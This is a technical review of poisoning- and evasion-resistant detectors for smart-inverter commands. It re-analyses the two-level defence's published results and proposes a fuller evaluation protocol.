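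The three-level model was trained on just 40 records from each of four public datasets and compared with ordinary two-level tuning. With random noise added to the test inputs, its squared error on diabetes data was 0.860, compared with 1.057 for the two-level model. The improvement on white wine data was much smaller, from 0.875 to 0.866. Neither model was tested against an actual poisoner, and the problem they were tested on has no detection threshold or forged commands.

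*A stochastic gradient method for trilevel optimization* (Giovannelli, Kent and Vicente, 2025) puts the attacker at the bottom level instead, where it alters the data after the model's weights are set, which is closer to evasion. On three public datasets, the three-level version gave the most consistent results under noise, although two-level versions had competitive running times.

A third level adds a lot of computation. The exact gradient contains third derivatives, which they approximate in practice. In their convergence proof, the number of bottom-level steps grows with the cube of the number of middle-level steps, so doubling the middle-level steps requires eight times as many bottom-level steps. The proof also assumes that the bottom-level objective has three continuous derivatives and that both lower levels are strongly convex. The Huber loss has only one continuous derivative, and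 the attacker's problem in the defence is not convex in general.

More generally, two-level problems can be hard to solve, and a third level can make them harder. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (2024) proves that two-level problems built from polynomials are hard for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most theorists believe contains problems harder than any in NP. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024) studies a game in which an attacker blocks items that a defender wants to pack. The two-level version is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ. Adding a level, in which the defender first protects some items, moves it to the next class up, Σ₃ᵖ. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (2026) credits Jeroslow (1985) with a similar result for multilevel problems in general. These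 are worst-case results for broad families of problems, so they do not prove that the problem is too hard to solve for a detector with four coefficients.

A defender can approximate the three-level problem by alternating between attack and defence. The defender searches for the poison and forged commands that do the most damage to the current detector, adds them to a list, and retunes λ and τ to do as well as possible against everything on the list. The defender repeats these steps until the search finds no attack more damaging than those already listed. This tunes the detector against attacks designed for it instead of a fixed set of old ones, but it offers no guarantee, because the search may miss the most damaging attack.

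## Testing a detector against both attacks

The only published test of the two-level defence uses simulated data from the 13-bus feeder. Ul Abdeen and colleagues falsified 10% or 30% of the 1,000 suspect commands, changing each by 40%, 70% or 100%, and left the 200 trusted records clean. They forged test attacks of the same three sizes and ran each of the 18 resulting combinations ten times.

Ul Abdeen and colleagues compared the two-level defence only with Jain's least-squares detector, whose τ they tuned on the trusted set to make the comparison fairer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the two-level defence first and least squares second.

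| Suspect commands falsified | Size of the false change | Attacks of 40% | Attacks of 70% | Attacks of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 86.4 / 85.3 | 93.8 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 92.2 |
| 10% | 70% | 84.4 / 82.9 | 94.5 / 93.8 | 95.4 / 95.0 |
| 10% | 100% | 85.1 / 82.5 | 92.6 / 91.1 | 94.6 / 93.4 |
| 30% | 40% | 82.8 / 81.5 | 94.1 / 91.8 | 94.0 / 93.7 |
| 30% | 70% | 82.6 / 75.3 | 95.0 / 87.5 | 92.0 / 89.2 |
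| 30% | 100% | 83.6 / 71.1 | 93.4 / 76.9 | 92.9 / 83.5 |

The two-level defence performed better in all 18 combinations. The hardest case for least squares combined the heaviest poisoning with the smallest attacks. In that case, the two-level defence led by 12.5 points, far more than the standard deviations across runs of 2.4 and 3.6 points.

With 10% of the commands falsified, the lead was only 0.2 to 2.6 points, always less than one standard deviation of the two-level defence's results. The lead appeared in all nine cases, which suggests a small but real advantage. If both detectors judged the same data in each run, comparing their results run by run would show whether the advantage is real.

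### Most of the small attacks probably got through

The paper also reports precision and recall, which it defines in the usual way. In the hardest case, the two-level defence has a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 63.2%. The detector probably caught only about 26% of the attacks, although the reported recall implies nearly two thirds.

Under the usual definitions, these two scores are consistent with the accuracy of 83.6% only if 38% of the test commands were attacks. The least-squares scores for the same case (71.1% accuracy, 44.5% precision and 47.3% recall) would require 26%. Both detectors were presumably tested on the same commands, and attacks made up only 20% of the trusted set, so the printed scores probably don't follow the usual definitions.

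The scores of both detectors fit closely if attacks made up about 22% of the commands and the printed precision and recall are averages over two classes, attacks and normal commands. An average of this kind, called a macro average, gives both classes equal weight however rare attacks are. For every 1,000 commands, the two-level defence would then have these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
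| Attack | 59 | 164 |
| Normal | 0 | 777 |

- Accuracy is (59 + 777) ÷ 1,000, or 83.6%.
- The detector catches 59 of 223 attacks (26.5%) and accepts all the normal commands (100%). The average is 63.2%.
- Every alarm is a real attack (100%), and 777 of the 941 commands without an alarm are normal (82.6%). The average is 91.3%.

All three match the printed scores. The same reading also fits the other 17 two-level results. For each, accuracy and recall imply that 17% to 22% of the commands were attacks. The precision calculated from these figures is within 0.1 points of the printed value in all but one case, where it differs by 0.9 points. This reading is still an inference, because the paper mentions no averaging and gives no counts.

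If a detector raises no false alarms, its recall on normal commands is 100%. The reported recall, R, is then the average of the attack recall and 100%, so the attack recall is 2R − 100%. The next table gives the result for the two-level defence.

| Suspect commands falsified | Size of the false change | Recall, attacks of 40% | Recall, attacks of 70% | Recall, attacks of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
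| 10% | 40% | 19% | 71% | 64% |
| 10% | 70% | 21% | 70% | 76% |
| 10% | 100% | 23% | 59% | 74% |
| 30% | 40% | 18% | 67% | 69% |
| 30% | 70% | 22% | 71% | 64% |
| 30% | 100% | 26% | 66% | 63% |

Accuracy hides this because a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 80%, or 78% in the hardest case, with 22% attacks. In that case, the two-level defence scores about six points above 78% and the poisoned least-squares detector about seven points below it. Roughly half of the defence's 12.5-point lead therefore comes from least squares scoring worse than a detector that never raises an alarm.

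The shortcut 2R − 100% fails for least squares in that case because the detector raised false alarms. Solving for both rates together gives an attack recall of roughly 5% and a false alarm rate of roughly 10%, so the poisoned detector was about twice as likely to raise an alarm on a normal command as on a forged one.

Ambiguous scores are common in this field. Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, reviewed 609 papers that propose industrial detectors. Only 59 reported the counts of true and false positives and negatives, which are needed to calculate precision, recall and other scores. At least a fifth of the papers that reported recall gave no score that takes normal data into account. The reviewers could not always tell whether an average included the normal class.

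### Why so many forgeries passed

A detector that raises hardly any false alarms but misses most small attacks probably has too high a threshold. Ul Abdeen and colleagues attribute the gap between precision and recall to the shortage of attacks in the data, and suggest that future work try methods that weight mistakes by how serious they are.

The units may have made the problem worse. In the one plotted example, the residuals run from 0 to about 0.6. When residuals are this small, the outer loss can push τ above most of the attacks, as in the units example in the previous section. That would fit these results if the search stopped before τ had passed all the attacks.

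Some of the missed attacks may also have been harmless. The threshold is a fixed amount of power, but the attack sizes are percentages of the correct command. On a dull morning the correct command might be 5% of the inverter's rated capacity, and a 40% forgery would change it by only 2% of capacity. That is well below Jain's 10% threshold and would hardly affect the voltage. At noon, with a correct command of 80%, the same forgery would change it by 32% of capacity. Each forgery counts as one attack, so the recall figures do not show which kind the detector missed. Counting only forgeries that push a voltage outside its safe limits would be more useful to an operator.

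Poisoning was probably not the main cause of the misses. Tripling the share of falsified commands changed recall on 40% attacks from 19% to 18%, from 21% to 22%, and from 23% to 26%. But the test includes no run with a clean suspect set, so the number of attacks the detector would have missed without poisoning is unknown.

### Competitors that the test left out

The lead over least squares does not show how much of the benefit comes from the Huber fit and how much from tuning λ to catch attacks. Separating the two would take a third detector, with a Huber fit, a λ set by hand and a τ tuned on the same trusted set.

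An even simpler competitor would ignore the suspect set and fit the formula's four coefficients to the 160 normal records in the trusted set. Estimating k coefficients by least squares from n clean records raises the variance of the prediction error by a fraction of about k/n. Here that is 2.5%, so the typical residual is about 1.2% larger than with perfectly known coefficients. With 1,000 clean records it would be 0.2% larger, an improvement too small to matter.

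If the trusted set is as clean and representative as the defence assumes, fitting the formula to that set alone might work as well as the two-level defence. The suspect set is valuable when the trusted set is very small or covers too few seasons and load levels, or when the model has many more coefficients. None of the 18 combinations tests those conditions.

The test also has no optimised or coordinated attack, and no stealthy poison of the kind described in the previous section.

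### Whether the two harms reinforce each other

The least-squares results give some idea of how the two attacks interact. With 30% of the suspect commands falsified, the accuracies at the four extremes were:

| Size of the false change | Attacks of 100% | Attacks of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 93.7% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 83.5% | 71.1% |

Increasing the false changes from 40% to 100% lowered accuracy by 10.2 points against large attacks and 10.4 points against small ones, so the two harms added up without reinforcing each other. Accuracy fell more against attacks of 70%, by 14.9 points, but the results with the heavier poisoning had a standard deviation of 9.9 points there, so the difference may be due to chance.

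False alarms probably explain why the harms added up. By the same recalculation as before, the heavier poisoning raised the false alarm rate from almost zero to about 8% in the left column and 10% in the right. Normal commands don't depend on the size of the attacks, so this part of the loss should be similar in both columns. By contrast, attack recall fell from about 68% to 46% for large attacks, but only from about 11% to 5% for small ones, because the detector was already missing nearly all of them.

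These figures do not show what a coordinated attacker could do. Suppose the small detector is again poisoned with the false record of 5.0, with τ raised to 1.15, and the attacker first planned to send 4.0 but is willing to reduce it to 3.0.

| | Command of 4.0 | Command of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean detector | Alarm | Alarm |
| Poisoned detector | Alarm | No alarm |

Neither change works alone, but together they do. If M is the share of attacks that the detector misses, the interaction is

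M(both) − M(poisoning only) − M(evasion only) + M(neither)

Here it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the largest possible value when neither attack works alone. A value of zero means that the combined harm equals the sum of the separate harms, and a negative value means that the harms overlap or that one attack hinders the other. This value cannot be calculated from the published test, which has no results for poisoning only, evasion only or neither.

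The measure has a ceiling: if evasion alone hides 95% of attacks, poisoning can add at most five percentage points. A tester should therefore also report the largest forgery that passes at a fixed false alarm rate. Pang and colleagues avoided the ceiling in a similar way. They held the attack's success constant and compared how much an attacker had to change when altering only the input, only the model, or both, using the same optimiser settings in all three cases.

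### A fuller test

A test that covers both stages could go as follows:

1. Split the records by time. Use the oldest for the suspect set, later ones for the trusted set and the latest for testing.
2. Poison the suspect set at several levels, starting at zero. Include random false records, stealthy ones, and ones optimised for a particular later attack.
3. Fit every detector to each version: least squares, a Huber fit with a hand-set λ, a fit to the trusted set alone, and the two-level defence. Compare them at the same false alarm rate as well as at the τ that each method chooses.
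4. Attack every fitted detector with the undisguised attack and with forgeries optimised against that particular detector, poison included.
5. Reject any false record or forged command that the plant could not produce.
6. Repeat the test with some of the trusted labels wrong.
7. Print the four counts for each combination, and calculate the interaction separately for each random seed, so that readers can see how much it varies.

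Running the evasion attack with no poisoning measures the damage evasion does alone, and running an undisguised attack against the poisoned detector does the same for poisoning. Ozbek and colleagues included clean runs in their SWaT benchmark, and *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* raises the share of poison from zero to 20% in seven steps. That paper also compares each optimised alteration with random noise of the same maximum size. The difference between the two success rates shows how much the attacker gains by choosing the direction of the change. For a detector that checks commands, the equivalent of noise is a forged command that differs from the correct one by as much as the optimised forgery does, but in a random direction.

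The fourth step requires little computation for the inverter's formula, because the rule in the previous section gives the best forgery for any fitted model. Optimising the poison in the second step is much harder.

A plausibility check matters even for simple forgeries. If the correct command is 60% of an inverter's rated capacity, raising it by 100% gives 120%, which a range check would reject without a learned detector, but cutting it by 100% gives 0%, a possible command to supply nothing. Ghosh and colleagues' checks for valid ranges and sudden jumps would suit recorded commands as well as sensor readings.

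### Splitting by time

Random splits can make a detector look better than it is, because neighbouring records end up in both the training and the test data. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a detector for connected devices and reported attack recall of 79.7% when no recording session appeared in both sets and 93.7% after a random split. Precision on attacks can fall at the same time, and the macro-averaged F1 stayed at 88%, so that average alone would not have revealed the change.

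How the data is split also affects how well a detector seems to resist evasion. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) compares a random split with one that trains on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tests on the rest. A convolutional network's score for resisting evasion fell from 0.909 with the random split to 0.803 with the split by time. Its false alarm rate on the later traffic was 1.6%, although the researchers had set the threshold for 1%.

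A stricter test would feed records to the detector one at a time, as they would arrive in a plant, and refit it on a schedule. Few researchers seem to do this. In *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) examined 18 studies that compare datasets for industrial control systems. None reported a streaming evaluation of this kind, and fewer than half used disciplined splits between training and test data.

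### Errors in the trusted set

The sixth step tests the assumption that both λ and τ depend on. With 200 trusted records, the tester could reverse 0, 2, 10 and 20 labels. Reversing 20 attack labels would hide half of the attacks from the outer level, so this is a much harsher test than reversing 20 labels at random.

Some tests should also use attacks that differ from those in the trusted set. A detector tuned on forgeries of 100% could be tested on forgeries of 40%, or on forgeries in the opposite direction. If recall falls sharply, the outer level has learned to catch little beyond the examples in the trusted set.

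### False alarms, missed commands and missed attacks

Jain's controller sends a command once a minute, or 1,440 a day. A 1% false alarm rate would mean about 14 false alarms a day at every inverter, and the 10% rate inferred for the poisoned least-squares detector would mean about 144.

A detector with a good F1 score may not be useful at a tolerable false alarm rate. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) tests detectors for the hidden traffic that attackers use to control infected computers. The combined detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.878 in the laboratory. With the false alarm rate held to 1%, one caught 13.2% of the malicious traffic and another caught none.

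Showing that false alarms are rare takes a lot of normal data. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent normal commands, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 normal commands without a false alarm, slightly more than two days of data. Consecutive commands resemble each other, so it would take longer than that.

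Recall for single commands can also be a poor measure of how well a detector catches whole attacks. If a detector has an independent 26% chance of catching each forged command, the chance of at least one alarm in ten is 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95%. But if the same load and the same poisoned model produce the same small residual every minute, ten forgeries may pass as easily as one. The tester should report how many attacks raise an alarm and how long the first alarm takes. Only 48 of the 609 papers reviewed by Lamberts and colleagues reported that delay.

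### Hardware trials

The two-level defence still appears to be untested on hardware or a physical testbed. Ul Abdeen and colleagues presented the work at a 2025 AAAI workshop on AI for cyber security. Their 2025 version has the same results as the earlier one and still lists a test on a real-time digital simulator as a future plan. Such a simulator calculates the state of a grid fast enough to exchange signals with real equipment. *Student Spotlight* (2025), a profile of the lead author by Virginia Tech's Sanghani Center, describes the defence but mentions no hardware trial.

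*Real-Time Testbed for Studying Cyberattacks and Defense in DER-integrated Smart Inverter Systems* describes a suitable set-up, which connects a real-time simulator to an emulated network. An attacker on that network changes readings on their way to the controller, which then sends harmful commands to the inverters. This set-up could test a detector at the inverter against a realistic attack, because the harmful commands would come from the genuine controller.

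To test both stages, the researchers would have to add a historian that the attacker can alter and a scheduled refit of the detector. An alarm changes what the inverter does, which changes the voltages and the next command, so the same poison and forgery could have a different outcome than in stored data. The trial should record voltages as well as alarms, to show whether forgeries that get past the detector do any damage.
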